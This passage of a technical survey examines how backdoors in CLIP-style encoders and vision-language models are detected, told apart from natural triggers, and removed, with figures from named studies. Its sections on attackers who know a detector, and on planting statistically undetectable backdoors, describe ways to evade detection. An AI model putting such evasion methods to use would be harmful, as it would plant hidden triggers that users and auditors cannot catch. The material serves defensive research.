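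The attack with unchanged captions on ViT-B/16 succeeded on only 19% of images, so the encoder had barely learned the trigger and there was little to detect. This makes the 71% less alarming. The failure to detect the faint second picture is more serious, since that attack succeeded on 95.8% of images with the same encoder. Plain $k$-dist detected this trigger much better than SLOF, with an AUC of 99.68% and 0.07% false alarms.

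Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data, whatever encoder the defender will train on it. All the triggers in the table worked reasonably well on the ResNet, so the test doesn't show whether this cleaning would work against a trigger that only a transformer learns.

The isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector from 2008, scored 99.73% on the ResNet patch attack, so most of the success comes from how conspicuous the poisoned images are rather than from the choice of formula. A method from supervised learning that looks for examples with unusually low training loss scored 27.9%, worse than guessing. In contrastive training, an example's loss also depends on the other examples in the batch, which makes it a noisy signal.

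The results on the larger CC12M dataset were similar for most triggers. SLOF's AUC on ResNet-50 was 99.50% for the patch and 89.73% for the patch with unchanged captions.

### With only the model: a suspiciously small trigger

A defender who has only a trained model can use trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) applied it to ordinary classifiers. One of the paper's examples of a backdoor is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture.

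Neural Cleanse searches for a separate trigger for each class $y$. In terms of the patch formula, with $F$ as the classifier and $x'$ as the image with the pattern $\delta$ added through the mask $m$, the search is

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{loss}\big(F(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model classifies the altered images as $y$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. Getting a clean model to assign every image to a given class should require a fairly large change. An attacker who plants a backdoor makes one class much easier to reach, so the trigger found for that class should be much smaller than those found for the other classes.

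The method measures this with an anomaly index. The index is the distance of a trigger's size from the median size, divided by the typical distance from the median. Suppose the triggers for a model's classes have a median size of 60 pixels and typically differ from it by 12 pixels. A class with a trigger of 18 pixels has an index of (60 − 18)/12 = 3.5. A value above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

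This works only if the target is one of the classes being searched. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor in an encoder with a picture of the digit "one" as its target, then trained three classifiers on its embeddings. The first classified digits, and Neural Cleanse gave it an index of 2.18, just enough to raise an alarm. The other two classified everyday objects and traffic signs, so the digit was not among their classes, and their indices of 1.23 and 1.49 were too low to raise an alarm.

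Zero-shot classification makes the problem worse, because the user can write any list of class descriptions. A defender could run the search against a particular caption, as Huang and colleagues did for the birthday cake, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, needs no labels or captions. It relies on the fact that a planted trigger gives very different images nearly the same embedding, wherever the target is. In one of their backdoored encoders, pairs of clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, and pairs with the trigger 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes images alike:

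$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\;\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ are the images in a batch, each with the same pattern added. (The paper defines its mask the other way round, so its printed formula would favour large triggers.) DECREE flags the encoder if the resulting trigger covers less than about a tenth of the image.

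Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was text about the digit "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that a text target is less concentrated because the attacker phrases it in several ways, and each phrasing has a slightly different embedding.

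The test set favours the method in several ways. All the encoders were ResNets, and the backdoored ones were included only if the attack was strong enough, which for image targets meant succeeding at least 99% of the time. The main experiments also used fixed patches. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may miss a stealthier attack that they tried, as well as triggers spread over the whole image. Requiring the trigger to be small makes sense for a patch but not for a faint pattern, which can cover every pixel.

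DECREE also doesn't search for text triggers, because it adjusts pixel values gradually and words are discrete. The text-encoder detector in *Assimilation Matters* avoids this problem by searching for a vector that doesn't have to match any word.

Another way to inspect a model is to train a second classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. For encoders, this takes a great deal of compute. Feng and colleagues note that one such method, MNTD, would need 2,048 examples of each kind, and that creating one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. Creating all 2,048 backdoored encoders on the same hardware would take about 11 years.

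### With one incoming image: progressive masking

A service can tolerate a backdoor in its encoder if it rejects the images that would activate the backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* tries to recognise such images using only the encoder and the image. It divides the image into a grid of 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order, recording the embedding after each step, until three quarters of the image is covered.

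As the masks cover more of a clean photo of a dog, the embedding should change gradually, because many parts of the photo contribute to it. If the photo contains a trigger, covering parts of the dog should change the embedding little at first, because the trigger largely determines it. Once the masks cover enough of the trigger to disable it, the embedding should jump to that of a partly covered dog.

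To detect the jump, the method groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links points within a chosen radius of one another. The method flags the image if the embeddings form more than one cluster. The radius is the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings, multiplied by 50 for CLIP and LLaVA or by 5 for smaller models.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.002 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.1. A later jump of 0.05 is within the radius, so the sequence stays in one cluster. With a trigger, the first five embeddings might be only 0.0002 apart on average. The radius is then 0.01, so the same jump splits the sequence into two clusters.

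The developers tested four attacks, one of them with two types of CLIP encoder. In each test, 5% of the images carried the trigger.

| Attack | Model | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% |
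| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BadVision's trigger is a faint perturbation over the whole image, so BackdoorIDS isn't limited to detecting patches. Two earlier detectors, PatchProcessing and DeDe, caught 41% and 7% of the BadVision images. Drupe, which makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, was harder for BackdoorIDS to detect. However, Drupe's trigger worked on only 49% of the images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught, so many of the missed images were harmless.

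The false alarms are a bigger problem. In the test with CLIP's ViT-B/32, the method flagged about 2,400 of the 2,500 triggered images and about 12,200 of the 47,500 clean ones, so about five in six alarms were false. If only one image in 10,000 carried the trigger, the method would raise about 2,700 false alarms for each correct one. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 4.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 61.4% to 46.9%, because the developers counted every rejected image as an error. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the encoder's output for some ordinary pictures also depends on a small region, such as a dog's face, and changes abruptly when a mask covers it.

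A coarser grid of 64 squares cut false alarms on the same CLIP encoder from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the share of triggered images caught from 95.8% to 86.4%. This setting would probably be better for a service that handles mostly harmless pictures.

The order of masking the squares made little difference across ten random orders. With the ViT-B/32, detection still worked under moderate JPEG compression but failed completely at quality settings below 40.

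### With a complete vision-language model: words that come up too often

When an attacker poisons the data used to train the language part of a vision-language model, the image encoder may contain no backdoor. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of the attack in the model's hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that aren't in the picture.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "dog" instead of "person" whenever a trigger is present. Guo and colleagues argue that the training also makes "dog" somewhat more likely when there is no trigger. Normally a clear picture of a person outweighs this bias. HalluProbe brings it out by comparing the model's predictions for a clean image $V$ and for a copy $V'$ so noisy that a person can make out only the outlines. For each candidate word $y$, it computes

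$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}(y) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell(y \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(y \mid V)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for $y$ as the next word, before it converts scores into probabilities. (Strictly, the candidates are tokens, which may be parts of words.) The experiments use $\lambda$ = 1.

Suppose the picture shows a skier. The model scores "skier" 9 and "dog" 4 with the clean image, and 7 and 6 with the noisy copy. The amplified scores are 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 for "skier" and 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". Visual contrastive decoding, an existing technique for reducing hallucinations, swaps the roles of the two images. Its scores would be 2 × 9 − 7 = 11 for "skier" and 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 for "dog".

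HalluProbe generates both descriptions for 100 ordinary photographs and keeps the words that occur only in the amplified version. It pools these words and subtracts the second most common word's share from the most common word's share. A difference above 0.023 counts as evidence of a backdoor. In a pool of 2,000 words, the most common word would need at least 47 more occurrences than the second. In a clean model, the hallucinated words should vary from photograph to photograph, so no word should lead by that much.

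Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe on three open models with about eight billion parameters each (InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL). They used six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions of the model for each combination of model and attack. HalluProbe detected 405 of the 432 backdoored models, or 93.8%. It was weakest on a trigger that shifts the colours of the image, detecting only 19 of the 24 LLaVA-NeXT models with that backdoor. The abstract gives an accuracy above 90%, but four of the 18 combinations fell slightly short of that.

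HalluProbe wrongly flagged two of the 24 clean versions of InternVL2.5, one of the 24 of LLaVA-NeXT and two of the 24 of Qwen3-VL. The overall false-alarm rate is about 7%, but this estimate is rough because all 24 versions of each model came from the same original release.

The researchers set the threshold using separate LLaVA-NeXT models with a known patch backdoor and did not adjust it for the other attacks. When they repeated the test with other substitutions, such as "horse" for "cat" or "train" for "boat", the results hardly changed. Neural Cleanse, which they adapted as one of five comparison methods, detected nearly all the models with simple patches. Of the 72 models with an attack that plants several target words, it detected only 20, while HalluProbe detected 68.

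Every attack in the test used poisoned text with fixed target words, which is what HalluProbe is designed to find. Guo and colleagues did not test Liu and Zhang's BadVision or the corner-picture attack by Lin and colleagues. BadVision changes the image encoder but not the language part, so there is no obvious reason it would make any word more likely in general. The corner-picture attack has no fixed target word. Guo and colleagues discuss clean-label attacks such as CBV, which they also developed, but give no detection results for them. They suggest that checking individual inputs may work better for these attacks.

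### Access, cost and coverage

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported cost | Main gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier detection | The training data and an encoder trained on it | 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, after about 100 GPU-hours of training | Poisoned images with unchanged captions; whole-image triggers on transformers |
| Neural Cleanse | A classifier, its list of classes and sample images | 5 to 16 minutes per classifier | Targets outside the list of classes |
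| DECREE | The encoder's weights and sample images | 15 to 20 seconds for a small encoder | Whole-image triggers and text triggers |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder and the incoming image | 0.2 seconds per image with CLIP, 3.2 with LLaVA | Heavily compressed images; many false alarms |
| HalluProbe | The model's weights and output scores, 100 photographs, and a known backdoored model to set the threshold | 32 minutes for LLaVA-NeXT | Targets that aren't fixed words; clean-label attacks |

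The success rates of these methods aren't comparable because they measure different things. An AUC of 99.86% describes how well a method ranks training images, while DECREE's 330 out of 333 is a count of encoders. After a false alarm from DECREE, the user might have to find another encoder, whereas BackdoorIDS's false alarms each affect only one image but recur for as long as the encoder is in use.

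Someone who downloads a CLIP encoder could sensibly start with DECREE, which takes less than a minute on a small model. A negative result would rule out only a strong patch backdoor. Checking incoming images covers more types of trigger but requires processing each image up to about 190 times. These passes run largely in parallel, and for LLaVA they add about a third to the normal processing time. Local outlier detection covers a wide range of triggers with little computation per image, but outsiders can't use it on OpenAI's CLIP encoders because they don't have the training data.

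### Attackers who know the method

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who controls the training and adds the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the loss, so that training lowers the score. SLOF's AUC instead rose from 99.86% to 100%. They explain that the attacker can make a poisoned image look normal within one batch, but the defender will compare it with a different random batch.

Someone who only posts pictures on the internet couldn't use that strategy. They could more realistically leave the captions unchanged, which makes detection harder and requires no knowledge of SLOF. Adding more poisoned images would help the attacker only at very high poisoning rates, and the cost rises steeply with the rate. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10,000 for poisoning 0.1% of a web-scale dataset, a thousand times the price for 0.01%.

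DECREE did worse against an informed attacker. Feng and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder with an added penalty on the similarity between triggered images. The smallest trigger DECREE could find had a relative size of 0.14, above the threshold of 0.1, so the encoder passed as clean. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, and the researchers conclude that an attacker can't easily have both stealth and a high success rate. But 70% would be enough for many attackers. They report only one encoder and one penalty strength, so a better compromise between stealth and success may exist.

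*BackdoorIDS* doesn't report a test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could train the encoder on partly covered triggers so that its response weakens gradually, without a sudden jump, as more of the trigger disappears. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test for HalluProbe either. An attacker could add noisy pictures without the trigger to the fine-tuning data, with captions that avoid the target word, to reduce the bias that HalluProbe measures. Both ideas are untested, but neither requires more access than the attacks themselves.

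### Tests on natural triggers

Of these methods, only local outlier detection and trigger inversion have documented results on suspected natural triggers. The outlier search could find the birthday cake because its 798 copies were spread among about 2.3 million pairs, so a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 copies on average. Each copy therefore looks isolated, for the same reason a poisoned image does.

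The search would probably miss a natural trigger with a more common source. Writing appears in many web images, so a picture of a labelled box should have plenty of neighbours. An isolated image also isn't necessarily a trigger, since the search ranked placeholders for missing pictures highly too.

Trigger inversion can find natural triggers directly, as it did when Tao and colleagues searched ordinary classifiers. A defender looking for an attack would count these triggers as false alarms.

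The two false alarms from DECREE may also be natural triggers. In each case, a small pattern gave nearly all images similar embeddings in an encoder that nobody had attacked. Feng and colleagues don't examine these patterns further. The other 109 clean encoders could still have natural triggers, because DECREE requires an average similarity of 0.99 between altered images, and much less similarity is enough to change a zero-shot label.

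BackdoorIDS and HalluProbe have been tested only on planted backdoors. Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs of objects with sticky notes would make a good test for BackdoorIDS. If the word on the note dominates the embedding, covering the word should make the embedding jump. The copies with the word painted over would show how often BackdoorIDS flags an image when the word is absent.

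## Can a natural trigger be told from a planted one?

Researchers can tell some natural triggers from planted ones by examining a model, but not reliably enough to accuse anyone. A company that scans an outside supplier's encoder and mistakes a natural trigger for a planted one may blame an honest supplier and throw away a model that was expensive to train. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) regard natural triggers as inevitable and argue that users shouldn't blame developers for them. In their view, users can keep a model that has only natural triggers if they handle it with care, but should reject any model with a planted one.

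Dismissing a natural trigger as a false alarm is also risky, because an attacker who finds it may be able to use it like a planted one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that natural triggers make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. This is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

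In TrojAI's competitions, teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a set that also included clean ones. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Trigger size helped little, because the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels and a scanner had to look for large triggers as well as small ones. When Liu, Shen and colleagues set the maximum trigger size at 3,200 pixels, a leading scanner called ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

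### Comparing the trigger with the target class

In one of the clean models, two classes of traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the trigger looked like the second sign's symbol. Building on cases like this one, EX-RAY assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted trigger consists mostly of other features.

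EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two signs. Copying these neurons' values from pictures of the second sign to pictures of the first must make the model answer with the second sign, and copying them the other way must make it answer with the first. EX-RAY then finds the neurons that separate pictures of the first sign with the trigger from the same pictures without it. If the two sets overlap a lot, it classifies the trigger as natural.

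This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. The assumption also doesn't hold for every trigger. Tao and colleagues' natural patches for a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels, so EX-RAY might classify them as planted. Liang and colleagues designed their planted trigger for CLIP to resemble real pictures of the target in embedding space, so EX-RAY might classify it as natural. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, and their method needs sample pictures for each pair of classes, which don't come with a CLIP encoder.

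### The shape of the loss around a trigger

AMDET, the text-encoder detector presented in *Assimilation Matters*, searches for a vector that makes a prompt's tokens alike and changes the prompt's meaning. Clean encoders can contain such vectors too, so AMDET filters them out by examining how the search loss changes around each vector. The paper reports a smooth, symmetrical basin around vectors from backdoored encoders and an irregular surface around those from clean encoders.

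They can't plot the loss in hundreds of dimensions, so they use a two-dimensional slice. With $L$ as the search loss, $v$ as the vector, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ as two perpendicular directions, the height of the surface is

$$H(\alpha,\beta) = L(v + \alpha\,\delta + \beta\,\eta)$$

The loss falls fastest in the direction $\delta$. At each interior point of a grid, AMDET computes two curvature values, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. A positive value means that the surface bends upwards, like the inside of a bowl. AMDET raises an alarm only if at least 80% of the values are positive and its requirements on token similarity and changed meaning are also met.

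In a one-dimensional example, suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The curvature at a point is the sum of the losses on either side minus twice its own loss, so it is 2 at each of the three interior points. All three values are positive, so AMDET would treat the vector as planted. If the losses were 4, 1, 2, 0 and 3, the curvatures would be 4, −3 and 5. Only two of the three (67%) are positive, so AMDET would treat the vector as natural.

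The developers attribute the difference to how the two kinds of vector arise. An attacker optimises the backdoor during training, so the developers expect its vector to lie at a minimum, where the surface curves upwards in every direction. The search finds a natural vector only after training, and it need not lie at a minimum.

This explanation is incomplete, because backdoor training adjusts the encoder's weights while the trigger stays fixed, and it minimises the attacker's loss, not AMDET's. AMDET's search adjusts the vector in both clean and backdoored encoders, so it should reach a minimum in both if it runs long enough. Support for the curvature test therefore has to come from the experiments.

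### Results on 3,600 encoders

AMDET was tested on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones, which had been fine-tuned only on ordinary captions. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long, and the target was the embedding of a text or an image. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of backdoored encoders that AMDET detects, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the other figures because each row covers equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

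| Encoder and target | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% | 13.3% |
| CLIP, image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% | 12.7% |
| LongCLIP, text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% | 13.0% |
| LongCLIP, image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% | 13.1% |
| SigLIP, text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% | 0% |
| SigLIP, image | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% | 0% |

The average F1 is 89.90%, but the errors differed by encoder. AMDET raised many false alarms with CLIP and LongCLIP, and none with SigLIP, where it missed more backdoors. For CLIP, the recovered vector's effect was on average 86% to 88% similar to the real trigger's, so the search had usually found the planted backdoor. For SigLIP, the similarity was only about 50%. AMDET's developers suspect that SigLIP's training loss spreads its embeddings out more, which would make the backdoor harder to recover.

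A separate experiment shows how much the curvature test contributes. The false-alarm rates in the next table assume equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, as in the main test.

| Share of curvature values that must be positive | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% | 58% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 75.65% | 97.33% | 31% |
| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% | 25% |

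At a higher threshold, an alarm is more likely to be correct, but the test misses more backdoors. (The paper's text states the opposite, but its figures are clear.) The curvature test therefore gives some information about whether a trigger is natural or planted. But no threshold in the table separates the clean encoders from the backdoored ones. Even at the strictest setting, about a quarter of the clean encoders had a vector in a surface smooth enough to pass as planted.

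At the standard threshold of 80%, precision is 75.65% here and about 87% for CLIP in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is inconsistent about the weights in the search loss, so the two experiments may have used different settings. An honest supplier's chance of being falsely accused is 13% on one set of figures and 31% on the other.

All the planted triggers were fixed strings that worked on any prompt, and none came from an attacker who tried to roughen the loss surface around the trigger. An attacker who knew about the curvature filter could try this by adding a term to the training loss, but the effect on AMDET is unknown.

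### How many alarms would be right?

Half of the encoders in the test had backdoors. Among encoders that people actually download, the share is unknown but presumably much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If $\pi$ is the share of encoders with backdoors, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

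If 100 of 10,000 CLIP text encoders have backdoors, AMDET catches about 92 of them at its recall of 91.67%. It also flags about 1,320 of the 9,900 clean encoders, because its false-alarm rate is 13.3%. Only 92 of the 1,412 alarms, or 6.5%, are correct. With the figures from the threshold experiment, that share falls to 3%.

A negative result is more useful than an alarm. Of the roughly 8,590 encoders that AMDET passes, about 8 have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, at least for the types of trigger tested. An alarm raises it from 1% to 6.5%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse anyone of planting a backdoor.

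For half of the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1%. The SigLIP results may meet that standard, since none of the 600 clean encoders raised a false alarm. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, in which case about six in ten alarms would be correct. The uncertainty is greater still because all 600 encoders came from the same original model.

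### Is a planted trigger just another feature?

Better measurements might reduce these errors, but *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one of their examples, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody has altered the training data. In another, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the trained model towards "cat".

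If cat owners had happened to take the same pictures of cats in hats, the dataset would be identical. A detector that used only the data would therefore give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. The same is true of a detector that uses only the weights, because identical data and training lead to the same range of models.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no universal detector can work without accounting for the attacker, unless the data has very few possible values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

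Both arguments allow for detectors that make good assumptions. Checkerboards rarely occur in the corners of web photographs with captions about bananas, so a defender who finds 300 such images has good reason to suspect an attack. Each detector described so far makes an assumption of this kind. Local outlier detection assumes that poisoned images are isolated, DECREE assumes that the trigger is small, and AMDET assumes that it lies in a smooth basin. An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to violate it, and a natural trigger can satisfy it by chance.

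### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the given label on unseen examples with feature $\phi$, on average, after training on $k$ examples that have this feature. The strength of the feature is

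$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some point. If 500 poisoned examples raise the score from −5 to 5, they add an average of 0.02 each, so at least one of them must add 0.02 or more. This doesn't prove the trigger is stronger than every natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a more effective backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

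To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example affected the result for every other one. Poisoned examples support one another, since each makes the model more likely to give the attacker's label to the rest. The method searches for groups with unusually strong mutual support and removes the examples that appear in them most often, usually 10% of the data.

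In eight experiments, models trained on the poisoned data classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the removal and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The assumption failed in one experiment, with 5% of the data poisoned. A random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned.

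The method cannot identify a dataset as clean. If it were given a clean dataset, it would remove the examples with the strongest natural feature. It is useful for finding the examples behind a powerful trigger, but it doesn't show who put them there. It also needs far too much compute for CLIP. Huang and colleagues reported roughly 100 GPU-hours per model for small CLIP encoders, so 100,000 models would take about 10 million GPU-hours.

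### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some networks can hold a planted backdoor that can't be detected even with complete access to the weights. Earlier work, beginning with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), had produced backdoors that no efficient test could detect, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, its results for users who can see the weights covered only networks with one hidden layer. The new proof covers deep networks and applies even to tests with unlimited computing power.

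It requires the first layer to be a matrix of random numbers that training never changes and that reduces the input to far fewer values. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel values.

The backdoor is a secret pattern $z$ that contains only +1s and −1s. The attacker chooses $z$ first and then draws the rows of the first layer, $A$, so that each gives almost zero when multiplied by $z$. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then for any input $x$

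$$g\big(A(x+z)\big) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax)$$

For example, let $z$ be (1, −1, 1, 1) and one row of $A$ be (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 1.0). Their product is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 0, yet the row looks random. In a real network $z$ is much longer, and using only $A$ to find a pattern that works nearly as well is as hard as problems that modern cryptography relies on. In small experiments, the secret pattern gave a result hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best pattern that three search algorithms found.

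This backdoor keeps the output almost the same when the input changes, whereas a trigger in CLIP changes the output and sends different inputs to one target. An attacker might use the backdoor to alter a picture without a matching system detecting the change. The proof also doesn't cover CLIP, because training sets CLIP's first layer and later layers compress the image's features further. It therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide a "banana" trigger in CLIP this way.

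"Undetectable" here means that the best possible test has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, when the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ values. In the researchers' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, $n$ was 784 and $m$ was 256, which gives 0.57, so the guarantee is weak for that network. Lowering the figure to 0.05 would require a first layer with 400 times as many inputs as output values. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact figures for real networks to future work.

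Honestly trained networks of this type also have patterns like $z$, but nobody can find them efficiently. A defender with unlimited computing power could find one, but that would not prove that the developer planted it, because an honestly trained network would probably have one too. The only difference is that a dishonest developer knows the pattern.

### Records and trusted earlier models

Natural and planted triggers differ in their history, so records of that history could help tell them apart when examining the weights is not enough. If a model file's checksum matches the one the original developer published, nobody has altered the file since its release. Image checksums recorded when a dataset was compiled would expose pictures that someone swapped in later through an expired web domain. Neither check would reveal a backdoor that was present from the start. Reese and colleagues recommend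 provenance checks as one of several safeguards and consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

Training records would have to be unusually complete to rule out the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because an auditor would need to know where the random numbers in the first layer came from. The dishonest developer uses the same data and weight updates as an honest one and changes only the procedure that generates those numbers. A developer could settle the question by generating them from a public random source that nobody controls.

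A developer can use the same construction to prove that they trained a model, though this doesn't show that they were honest. They keep $z$ secret and later reveal it, and anyone can then check it by comparing the network's outputs for two inputs.

A trusted earlier version of the model is often easier to obtain than full records. If a trigger works equally well on the original encoder and on a supplier's fine-tuned copy, the supplier probably didn't plant it. If it works only on the copy, the fine-tuning created it, on purpose or by accident.

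AMDET already depends on such a comparison and still raises false alarms for clean CLIP encoders, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a trigger is natural or planted. AMDET also assumes that the earlier model is clean, and OpenAI's original CLIP has no public predecessor to compare it with.

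## Can triggers be removed without damaging the encoder?

Defenders can usually weaken a planted trigger by cleaning the data before training or fine-tuning the finished encoder. These methods often reduce the trigger's success rate to below 1%, but they also lower accuracy by a few percentage points. Natural triggers are harder to remove. Adversarial fine-tuning protects CLIP against faint perturbations but not against patches, and the methods that stop written words from misleading CLIP work by reducing its ability to recognize text.

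### Deleting suspicious data and retraining

To detect backdoor samples, Huang and colleagues scored every image-caption pair in poisoned versions of Conceptual Captions with DAO, a refinement of the outlier score SLOF. They deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for six of the eight attacks. It was 9.6% for the colour filter and 15.0% for a combination of three triggers with different targets.

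Deleting 10% of the data removes about 230,000 pairs to get rid of between 230 and 2,300 poisoned ones, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet never fell by more than about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of useless data in the set, such as placeholders for missing pictures. They also found that deleting 1% was enough for the patch and 5% for the other triggers they tried.

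The loss looks small partly because of how it was measured. The encoders were only about 17% accurate before, so a one-point drop is about 6% of their accuracy. Pictures of unusual subjects also get high outlier scores, and removing them would hardly change the results of a test on 1,000 common classes. When Huang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the embeddings, average accuracy over seven datasets usually changed by less than a point, but in one case it fell from 57.3% to 54.2%.

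Retraining an encoder that was trained on hundreds of millions of pairs would repeat most of the original expense, and only someone with the data could do it.

### Training on poisoned data

Two earlier methods try to prevent the encoder from learning the trigger. RoCLIP, from the 2023 paper on robust contrastive pre-training, periodically replaces ordinary training with a phase in which it distorts the images and pairs each one with a similar caption from a changing pool instead of its own. An image of a dog with a checkerboard is then no longer always paired with the attacker's caption about a banana.

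SafeCLIP (2024) first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone, so neither can learn a link between a trigger and a caption. It then sorts the image-caption pairs into a safe set and a risky set, and uses only the safe pairs for CLIP's usual training, which matches images to captions.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with their own. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, and its last row gives the range of clean accuracy.

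| Trigger | Ordinary training | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | 10% deleted, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint second picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% |
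| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 16.2–17.1% | 12.2–12.8% | 16.7–17.6% | 15.8–16.7% |

RoCLIP reduced the encoder's accuracy by about a quarter. SafeCLIP did not reduce it, but the colour filter and the faint second picture still worked on more than half of the images. They survived because SafeCLIP's sorting step detected them poorly and let poisoned pairs into the safe set. Its AUC for detecting poisoned images was 83% for the patch, but only 57% for the faint picture and 46% for the colour filter (guessing gives 50%).

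Huang and colleagues also combined the approaches by deleting the outliers and then adding a loss that compares images with images and texts with texts. No trigger then succeeded on more than 0.3% of images, and accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%.

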